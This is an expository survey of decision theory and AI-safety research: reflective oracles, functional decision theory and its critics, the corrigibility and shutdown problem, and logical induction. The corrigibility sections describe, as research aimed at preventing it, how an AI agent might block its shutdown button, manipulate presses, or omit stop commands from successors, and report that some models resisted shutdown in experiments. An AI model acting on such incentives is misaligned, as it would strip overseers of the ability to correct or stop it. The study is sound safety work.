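*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this circularity with an imaginary device, an oracle that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number. The program can consult the same oracle, even about itself. For example, a program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output whichever the oracle called less likely. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, half the time each way. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

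An agent with a reflective oracle can predict other agents that are just as powerful, treating them as an ordinary part of the world. But these agents use causal decision theory, so they would still defect against a copy of themselves. Reflective oracles don't explain how an agent should choose when its equals can predict it.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applied the oracles to an older question in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their result assumes that each player chooses the best response to its beliefs, and that those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability to what the other players actually do. The problem is to find a large set of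 strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

For example, take the set of strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If a player expects the opponent to use a strategy from this set, the player's best response is also in the set. If we add "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

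Leike and colleagues built a set that contains every strategy a computer can carry out, along with the best responses. They also covered players who do not know the rules of the game. These players may never learn the rules if they are too cautious to try experiments that could do permanent harm. They learn enough if they repeatedly pick one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act on it for a while. Their play then gets arbitrarily close to an equilibrium.

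Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, found in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. Both results are theoretical. An algorithm can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but nobody can tell at any point how close it is.

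### Functional decision theory

MIRI's main proposal for how an agent should choose when others can predict it was functional decision theory (FDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function. An agent that follows FDT chooses the output that would have the best results if every computation of the function returned it. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent computes the same function, so its prediction matches the agent's choice, just as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum.

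They compared FDT with the two standard theories on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent must choose between taking only box B and taking both box A and box B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has already left.

In the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. In the table, p is the probability that box B is already full, and q is the agent's probability of avoiding cancer.

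| Theory | Only box B | Both boxes | Not smoking | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
| Functional | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |

An evidential agent takes one box and gives up smoking, because smoking would be bad news about its health. A causal agent takes both boxes and smokes. A functional agent takes one box, because the predictor's decision depends on the agent's decision function. It also smokes, because the lesion does not depend on that function.

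Yudkowsky and Soares thought this combination was best, but they admitted that the lesion problem is confused, because if everyone followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be evidence of anything.

FDT differs from both standard theories when the agent already knows what the predictor did. In one example, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will rescue it only if she believes it will pay her $1,000 in town. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Neither a causal nor an evidential agent would see a reason to pay once in town, so she leaves both to die. A functional agent would pay, so she rescues it.

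FDT does not solve the problem of logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares assumed that the agent already has a map of what depends on its decision function, and they did not know how it could learn one. They called the lack of a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

### What philosophers made of it

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, presented FDT at a philosophy workshop in May 2017 and later appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). In the title problem, Death has perfectly predicted which city a man will be in tomorrow and will meet him there. Fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. A causal agent that expects to stay would rather flee, and one that expects to flee would rather stay. A functional agent accepts that it will meet Death either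 way, so it stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's longer paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asked readers to imagine that they can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and that nothing like this will happen to them again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz called this recommendation "insane", since the blackmail has already happened.

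The philosopher William MacAskill gave a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, posted on LessWrong in September 2019. In it, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. Under FDT, you should take the left box. MacAskill thought that under any plausible theory, people who know exactly what each choice will bring should choose the best outcome.

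Demski replied in the comments that one should judge a rule by its average result, as calculated before the prediction is made. If you value your life at $10^15, always going left costs an average of 10^15 ÷ 10^24 dollars, or a billionth of a dollar, while always going right costs $100. Demski thought this was a fair standard because a decision problem should specify how people come to be in it. MacAskill and Schwarz thought the average no longer matters once you can see the bomb or the blackmailer.

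Demski's standard suits MIRI's purpose fairly well, because programmers choose an AI's rules before it meets any predictors. But that doesn't mean they should choose FDT. Schwarz would instead build a causal agent that cares about others. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma counts both payoffs equally, cooperating gives a total of 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 3 rather than 2 against a defector, so both players cooperate without a new decision theory. MacAskill expected the best rules for an AI to be messy and to depend on its surroundings and computing power.

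MacAskill also asked how one could tell whether a predictor is computing the agent's function. The predictor might only know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT would then apparently recommend taking both boxes, even though the predictions could be just as accurate. Demski answered that FDT was deliberately vague, and that other theories also have trouble with agents that are computer programs.

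FDT's supporters were least able to answer a criticism about logical counterfactuals. Schwarz pointed out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so supposing that the function gives a different output might imply that the box holds a million dollars, or that it holds a round square. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argued that people can mostly avoid this problem. They do not know exactly which function describes their decisions, so they can suppose that they have a different one, which is possible. An AI that knows its own source code may not be able to do this. Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, thought the problem was solvable for such an AI too, but did not offer a complete theory.

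In July 2026, the post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* described the debate as an impasse and proposed treating FDT as a theory of commitment. In August, *When to take one box, when to take two* defended the causal answer to Newcomb's problem but called FDT "an interesting alternative". It also connects the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem through a series of intermediate cases, including one in which the lesion affects how people make decisions rather than whether they want to smoke. An FDT agent should apparently still smoke in that case, so its disagreement with a causal agent must begin closer to Newcomb's problem.

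## Can an AI be designed not to resist correction?

An agent with an excellent method of making decisions could still have the wrong goals. Programmers can usually fix a faulty program by stopping it and changing the code. But an agent normally rates a change to its utility function as a loss, as the agent that calculates digits of π would, so a very capable one would have a reason to prevent the repair. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong asked whether designers could build an agent without that reason. It was the agenda's supporting paper on tolerance of human error.

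### What a corrigible agent would do

Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, it should:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tell the programmers
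- keep the programmers able to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other systems.

Soares and colleagues considered two simple ways to stop an agent from resisting correction and found both inadequate. One was to subtract points from the agent's score for deceiving its programmers or blocking the button. But the agent would still gain by misleading them, so it would search for methods that their definition of deception did not cover. Even if the search failed, the programmers would have built a system that looks for ways to harm them. The researchers compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

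Programmers could also leave the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it learns from people. Suppose they tell it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and expect to control it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist if people tried to switch it off to avoid being drugged, because it would be uncertain only about what satisfies people, not about whether satisfaction was the right goal.

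### The shutdown problem

To make the question precise, Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes one action, sees whether the programmers press the button, and then acts again. The setup was a small model of correction in general, and nobody expected to fit real AI systems with exactly this button. The problem is difficult only if the agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building other agents without one.

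The programmers start with two utility functions. One, U_N, describes the agent's normal goal and may contain mistakes. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
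4. It has reason to build other agents, including successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation gives the agent a utility of 10 and shutdown gives it 1. The programmers will press the button with probability one half, and the agent can block it by giving up 1 unit of utility. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Blocking the button gives it 10 − 1 = 9, so it does that instead.

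Making shutdown more attractive can cause the opposite problem. If shutdown were worth 20, the agent would try to get someone to press the button. An agent that could not reach the button might do something harmful to alarm its programmers into pressing it. Soares and colleagues proved that the reward for shutdown can always be set low enough that the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press, or high enough that it will accept one to cause a press.

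In this example, a value of exactly 10 would remove both incentives at first. But if the agent then won the lottery, it would expect more than 10 from normal operation and would again have a reason to prevent shutdown.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward for shutdown to keep the two cases equal. Soares and colleagues used a version of it:

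U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here a is the agent's first action, and E is the expected value given that action and whether anyone presses the button. The term f(a) adds the value the agent would have expected from normal operation and subtracts the value it expects from shutdown.

In the example, the added utility is 10 − 1 = 9. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is now 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 10. Blocking the button still gives it 9, so it leaves the button alone. If someone presses the button, the agent's last action cannot change the added utility, so the agent does best by shutting down.

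Soares and colleagues proved that this agent will not accept even a tiny loss on its normal goal just to change the chance that someone presses the button. Before it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that has the normal goal and believes nobody will press the button.

### Why indifference is not enough

An agent that acts as if nobody will press the button has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software to control construction machinery. Including a stop command would reduce its normal result from 10 to 9.9. Without the command, the machines would keep running after a shutdown, which U_S rates at −1,000. The utility added to compensate for a shutdown would rise to 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent would still get 10 in total if someone pressed the button. With the stop command, it would get 9.9 in either case, so it leaves the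 command out. For the same reason, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to build shutdown into a successor. The design therefore fails the fourth requirement completely.

The agent can also increase its payment by arranging when presses happen. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then, if the button hasn't been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected value of normal operation without a press is 10. The payment raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so building the arm is worth 10, compared with 5 for watching.

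If some other device would press the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove the device. An agent that cannot reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people press the button. These incentives violate the second and third requirements.

Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable. The agent behaves as if pressing the button on tails prevented tails, much as an evidential agent gives up smoking, even when smoking is harmless, because smoking is evidence of poor health. A better treatment of counterfactuals might correct this, though MIRI did not have one. The construction problem looked harder because the compensation itself causes it. Armstrong's own version avoids this problem, but makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

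It was also unclear what the programmers should ask for. An agent told to ensure above all else that its successors can be stopped might waste enormous resources checking them again and again. Even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping its machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down could require parts of the agent to run for days.

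Soares and colleagues wrote that a solution to the shutdown problem "does not yet exist" and suggested that one might require giving up utility functions altogether. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein also considered an agent that has little effect on the world, which would limit the damage from mistakes. Such an agent was no easier to define, because an agent's memory is physical and programmers cannot simply forbid it to affect the physical world.

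*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a later design that meets six requirements, but only under several conditions. For example, the agent's original goal must not itself create an incentive to manipulate the button, and the designers must take some physical precautions.

### Interrupting an agent while it learns

AI researchers generally liked this topic better than highly reliable agent design, and by the end of 2016 two groups that included people from outside MIRI had published related results. (MIRI's own machine-learning agenda of that year broadened the subject to averting instrumental incentives in general.)

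Armstrong, by then a MIRI research associate, worked on one of these results with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind (MIRI, *new paper safely interruptible agents*, 2016). Their paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it went out.

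Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treated an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of its task. With this approach, a common method called Q-learning works without changes. It estimates an action's value as if the robot will take the best available action next, so a forced stop does not lower the estimate in the long run. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that really came next, even if a person forced it. Sarsa can therefore learn to avoid interruptions, but a small change fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a similar result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

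These results assume that the reward function is correct, so they address a side effect of human intervention, not mistaken goals. They also require the robot to ignore some button presses at random, because if it always obeyed, it might never explore enough to learn its task. The chance that it obeys rises towards certainty over time, but a button that the robot sometimes ignores early in training is an awkward safety measure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only particular algorithms and only what they learn in the long run. A robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no more reason to keep its button working than the indifferent agent had.

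### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Open Philanthropy helped fund, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Stuart Russell tried to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is not sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

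Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants will allow the action if it is good and press the off switch if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot leaves the switch alone. A press gives the robot useful information, because it shows that the action would have been bad.

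This works only if the robot is uncertain about what the human wants and the human chooses reasonably well. If she makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2, the same as acting immediately. If she errs more often, the robot does better by disabling the switch. When the robot is 90% sure its action is good, disabling the switch becomes better once her error rate exceeds just 10%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

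Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

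Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a MIRIx workshop, worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considered a human who sends the robot information about her preferences. If her reasoning is imperfect, a robot with no uncertainty will disable the switch.

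The objection that Soares and colleagues raised to uncertain goals also applies to the game. A robot may misunderstand how human behaviour reveals human preferences, or may not consider the right preferences possible. It could then be sure that its action was good and treat a press of the shutdown button as human error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) showed that agents of this kind can fail every requirement for corrigibility if their model of what people want is wrong. An agent that considered every possible world and every possible set of values might avoid this, but nobody could run it. People need a shutdown button most when their other precautions have failed, and giving the robot a correct understanding of human preferences is one of those precautions.

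### Agents with incomplete preferences

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, proved more general results than those of Soares and colleagues. He did not assume that agents maximise expected utility, though his weaker assumptions still describe fairly orderly preferences. One theorem states that an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers to shut down will try to get it pressed. Another states that a patient agent will accept a worse result now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses.

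It is also hard for a useful agent to have no preference about shutdown. Thornley imagined an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one. Between two runs of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank any two outcomes as better, worse or exactly equal, at most six of these pairs can be equal. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one, which gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

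In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposed dropping the assumption that an agent can rank everything. He would train an agent to have preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths. The agent would choose at random between different lengths.

Thornley compared this to a person choosing ice cream. The person might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No utility function can represent these preferences, because if pistachio and plain mint had equal scores, mint with chips would have to score higher than pistachio. Soares and colleagues had thought a solution might have to do without utility functions, but did not know what could replace them.

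With some further conditions, Thornley proved that such an agent acts as if it were certain that it could not affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. It will therefore not give up anything to prevent shutdown, even if its only goal is to make paperclips. Thornley thought this simple pattern of choice would be easier to train than a general dislike of resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent is allowed to avoid shutdown by satisfying its user, but not by manipulating the user.

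Some critics argue that someone could lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades until it paid for something it could have had for nothing, which would give the agent a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley replied that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports his position with theorems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an AI that has incomplete preferences and is also uncertain about what people want.

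A more practical objection is that the agent may be less useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examined an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues used Thornley's method to train agents to collect coins on a small grid. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but one trained with Thornley's method presses it only half the time, and would do so however many coins it missed as a result. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not count this loss, because it compares each result only with the best possible one in a game of the same length. They acknowledged the difference.

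Thornley also took on a narrower task than MIRI had. He wanted an agent that does not resist shutdown, and set aside whether it would repair its safety measures or build them into its successors. Utility indifference had failed most clearly on those two requirements.

### Is resistance likely?

Thorstad doubted that the theorems show much about catastrophe. He argued that if people urgently ask an AI to shut down, their request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, which gives an AI that cares at all about what they want a reason to stop. He wrote that his dog does not always do as he wants, "but he will not eat me". To conclude that an AI would ignore an urgent request to shut down, one has to assume that it cares very little about people or badly misunderstands them. MIRI wanted corrigibility for that case, and Thorstad's argument is only about how likely it is. According to Thorstad,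 several leading models have resisted shutdown in experiments, though clearer instructions usually stopped the resistance.

Christiano has argued that ordinary training might make an AI corrigible, which formal designs have not done. If trainers reward an AI for deferring to people and penalise it for avoiding shutdown, it may become corrigible enough to help correct its remaining faults, and so become more corrigible over time. *The Veto Variable* describes this argument as influential but finds no result that settles whether training works this way or produces AI systems that protect their own goals.

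## How can a reasoner assign probabilities to unproved mathematics?

Three of the agenda's other problems needed progress on logical uncertainty. MIRI's researchers published their main answer to it, logical induction, in September 2016.

Anyone with a computer can check whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. But someone who has to bet before doing the calculation would sensibly put the probability at one tenth, because there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them.

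Ordinary probability theory does not allow this answer. One of its rules is that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the digit really is a 7, that fact follows from mathematics alone, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues pointed out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a perfect reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same rule makes the probability of a 7 equal to 0.

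Standard probability theory was built for uncertainty about the world, such as how an unseen coin toss came out, which we can settle only by looking. It does not account for logical uncertainty, which we can settle by thinking.

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed fixing it by applying the rule only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof. Mathematicians clearly have probabilities for unproved statements. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and his co-authors felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, but they had no theory of how much to raise it.

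### Two methods that did not fit together

We would like a reasoner to respect the logical relations it can recognise. For example, a digit has exactly one value, so the probabilities of its ten possible values should add up to 1. We would also like it to learn from statistics, so that it gives each value a probability of one tenth if it knows nothing better. In April 2016 MIRI's researchers published a paper on each of these goals, but neither paper's method achieved both.

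The paper on logical relations was *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016). Logicians call probabilities coherent if every theorem has probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add up correctly. No program can calculate coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove this in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, roughly as follows. If a program could calculate them, it could also go through all the statements of arithmetic in order, accepting each one or its negation so that everything accepted so far has a joint probability above zero. The result would be a complete and consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no program can produce such a set.

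A program can still produce probabilities that become coherent in the limit as its running time grows. Demski had described one in 2012. But coherence in the limit is a weak requirement. A program could meet it while giving a theorem any probability at all until it found a proof, and then switching to 1. Such a program would give no useful estimate of a long calculation's result until the calculation was over.

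Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set a stronger requirement. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes out an endless list of triples of statements, and exactly one statement in each triple is provably true. (Polynomial time means that the time to write the nth entry grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n².) On day n, the reasoner's three probabilities for the nth triple must add up to nearly 1, with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. This must hold even if the proofs are far too long for the reasoner to have found. Two smaller conditions are that the probability of a contradiction goes to zero, and that the probabilities approach a limit along any list generated in polynomial time in which each statement implies the next.

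These conditions are enough to make the reasoner recognise theorems early. If each theorem in a list that can be generated quickly is grouped with two copies of a contradiction, exactly one of the three statements is true, so their probabilities must approach a total of 1. The contradiction's probability approaches 0, so the theorem's probability must approach 1.

The paper included an algorithm that meets the conditions. It runs randomly chosen programs, favouring short ones, and treats their output as claims about which statements are true. It keeps a program's claims if it can find no contradiction with those it has already kept. A statement's probability is the chance that it ends up among the kept claims. But the researchers had no reason to think that the algorithm would assign a probability of one tenth to the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7.

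In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) took a statistical approach, studying a learner that sees the results of small calculations and has to predict the results of large ones. The usual method is to consult many forecasters and follow the one with the smallest total error so far. They used a game about coins to show why this method fails when results take longer and longer to arrive.

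Suppose two forecasters predict four fair coin tosses. Before seeing each result, they predict the first toss once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and the fourth 1,000 times. The honest forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 each time. The gambler always gives heads a probability of 1, so its squared error is 0 for heads and 1 for tails. If the first three tosses land tails, the gambler's total error is 111 and the honest forecaster's is 27.75. If the fourth then lands heads, the gambler's total stays at 111 while the honest forecaster's rises to 277.75, so the gambler has the better record despite being wrong about three of the four tosses.

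Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions made after the result of the previous one was known. Each coin then counts once, and the gambler gains nothing by repeating its bet. They proved that EvOp's predictions converge to the best possible ones on any part of the sequence where at least one forecaster predicts optimally. Convergence may take an enormous time. The paper gives bounds on that time, but adds that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement".

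Their theorem was also about random coins, whereas the digits of π are fixed. The researchers did not yet have a satisfactory definition of a fixed sequence that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. They also had no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to 1.

### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction met both demands with a single rule about betting, adapted from an old argument for the laws of probability. According to that argument, if someone's probabilities break the laws, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. Taken strictly, everyone fails this test, because a bookmaker can exploit any theorem the bettor doesn't know. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the test by considering only bookmakers whose strategies a computer can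 work out quickly.

They imagined a market that sells shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 corresponds to a probability of 30%. The definition has four parts:

- Market: a program that gives every statement a price between 0 and 1 on each day.
- Deductive process: a growing list of proved statements. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
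- Trader: a set of instructions for each day about how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. A computer must be able to write the instructions for day n in polynomial time, and the size of each order must change smoothly with the prices.
- Exploitation: each day, value the trader's cash and shares under every way of calling statements true or false that fits the proved list and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise above every limit.

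A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. The main theorem is that for every deductive process, some program produces a logical inductor.

Suppose a market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at $0.30 for one distant digit of π after another. A trader that sells one share each time receives $0.30 and pays out $1 in about one case in ten, so its average gain is $0.30 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.20 a bet. After 1,000 bets it is about $200 ahead, and its winnings keep growing.

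The trader must also limit its possible losses. If it sold 1,000 shares before the deductive process had settled any of them, nothing proved by then would rule out every one of those digits being a 7, in which case it would owe $1,000 against the $300 it had received. So it sells one share and waits for the result before selling another, much as EvOp waits for one result before counting the next prediction. A run of 7s would still cost it money, but if the digits behave as if they were random, its gains grow without limit while its worst loss stays finite.

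A market that stays at $0.30 is therefore not a logical inductor. A market that stays at $0.05 is not one either, because a trader who buys would gain $0.05 a bet on average. The price has to approach $0.10, assuming that no fast method can predict the digits. If one could, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to reflect its predictions.

The same rule makes prices respect logical relations between statements. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two statements is true, but neither has a proof of its own. Shares in one sell at $0.20 and shares in the other at $0.30. A trader buys ten of each for $5. At least one set of ten is worth $10 under every assignment of truth values that fits the proof, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase without limit.

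Logical induction reconciles the approaches of the two April papers because a trader can profit if market prices fail to reflect either a statistical pattern or a logical relation.

The definition values shares under every assignment that fits the proofs so far. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares instead paid out only when somebody proved the statement, their prices would measure the chance of a proof. Shares in a statement that can never be proved or refuted would then be worth nothing, and so would shares in its negation. Under the actual definition, both can keep positive prices, which add up to 1 in the limit.

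### How the algorithm finds the prices

The algorithm simulates the traders and sets prices that give them nothing to exploit. Each day it does the following:

1. It takes more traders from a list that eventually includes every efficiently computable one.
2. It cuts back each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a fixed budget. Otherwise, one reckless trader's losses could hide another's profits.
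3. It combines the traders into a single "trading firm", designed so that if any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too.
4. It looks for prices at which the firm has nothing to gain, and publishes them as the day's probabilities.

The last step seems circular, because the firm's orders depend on the prices and the prices must depend on the orders. The problem is worse for some statements, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true, and everyone should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, it is false, and everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would satisfy them.

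This is why orders have to change smoothly. If a trader buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. To handle many statements at once, the algorithm uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem implies that if a smooth rule raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1, then the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either does not want to trade or wants to buy at $1 or sell at $0, where it cannot profit.

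If no firm can exploit the market, no trader can, because the firm would have shared in the trader's success.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that philosophers, logicians and others had wanted in a good reasoner. They designed the algorithm to have only two of them: a computer can run it, and efficient traders cannot exploit it. They then proved that ten more follow. This is the best evidence that the criterion is more than an arbitrary definition, although many of the ten hold only in the long run.

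Most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the result were false. One result, for example, is that the price of every statement converges. If a price kept swinging between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could buy at the bottom and sell at the top, gaining $0.20 on each swing. The prices are also coherent in the limit. If a theorem's price settled at $0.90, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, paying $0.90 for something worth $1.

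A more surprising theorem is that prices can become accurate long before proofs are available. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. Running the program proves it for any particular input, but this might take a million days for the hundredth input and far longer for the next. The statement "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is still quick to write down, and by day n a logical inductor's price for it is close to $1, getting closer as n grows. The prices of the three separate outputs also add up to nearly $1, even when nothing yet indicates which one is right.

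Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to the story of the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan produced remarkable formulas, often without rigorous proofs. In the researchers' version, Hardy checks many of the formulas, finds them correct, and begins to trust new ones well before he can prove them.

Logical inductors are also well calibrated, within limits. Of the statements priced at about $0.80 when their turn came, about 80% are true in the long run, provided that the proportion settles down. It may not settle if the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and everything in a block is true or false together. The proportion then swings back and forth, as it did for the coin-tossing gambler. A price of $0.50 is still right for each statement, but the proportion that are true will at times be far from 50%.

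Statements that nobody can prove or refute keep a price strictly between 0 and 1. If such a statement's price fell towards zero, a trader with $1 could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, a third at 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 but would own more and more shares, each worth $1 under some consistent assignment of truth values.

One such statement is that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which cannot be proved from its own axioms. A logical inductor based on those axioms never becomes certain of it. But for any computable length limit, however fast it grows with n, the probability the inductor assigns to "no proof shorter than this limit leads to a contradiction" approaches 1 as n increases. The inductor therefore becomes confident that any search for a contradiction that somebody could actually carry out will find none.

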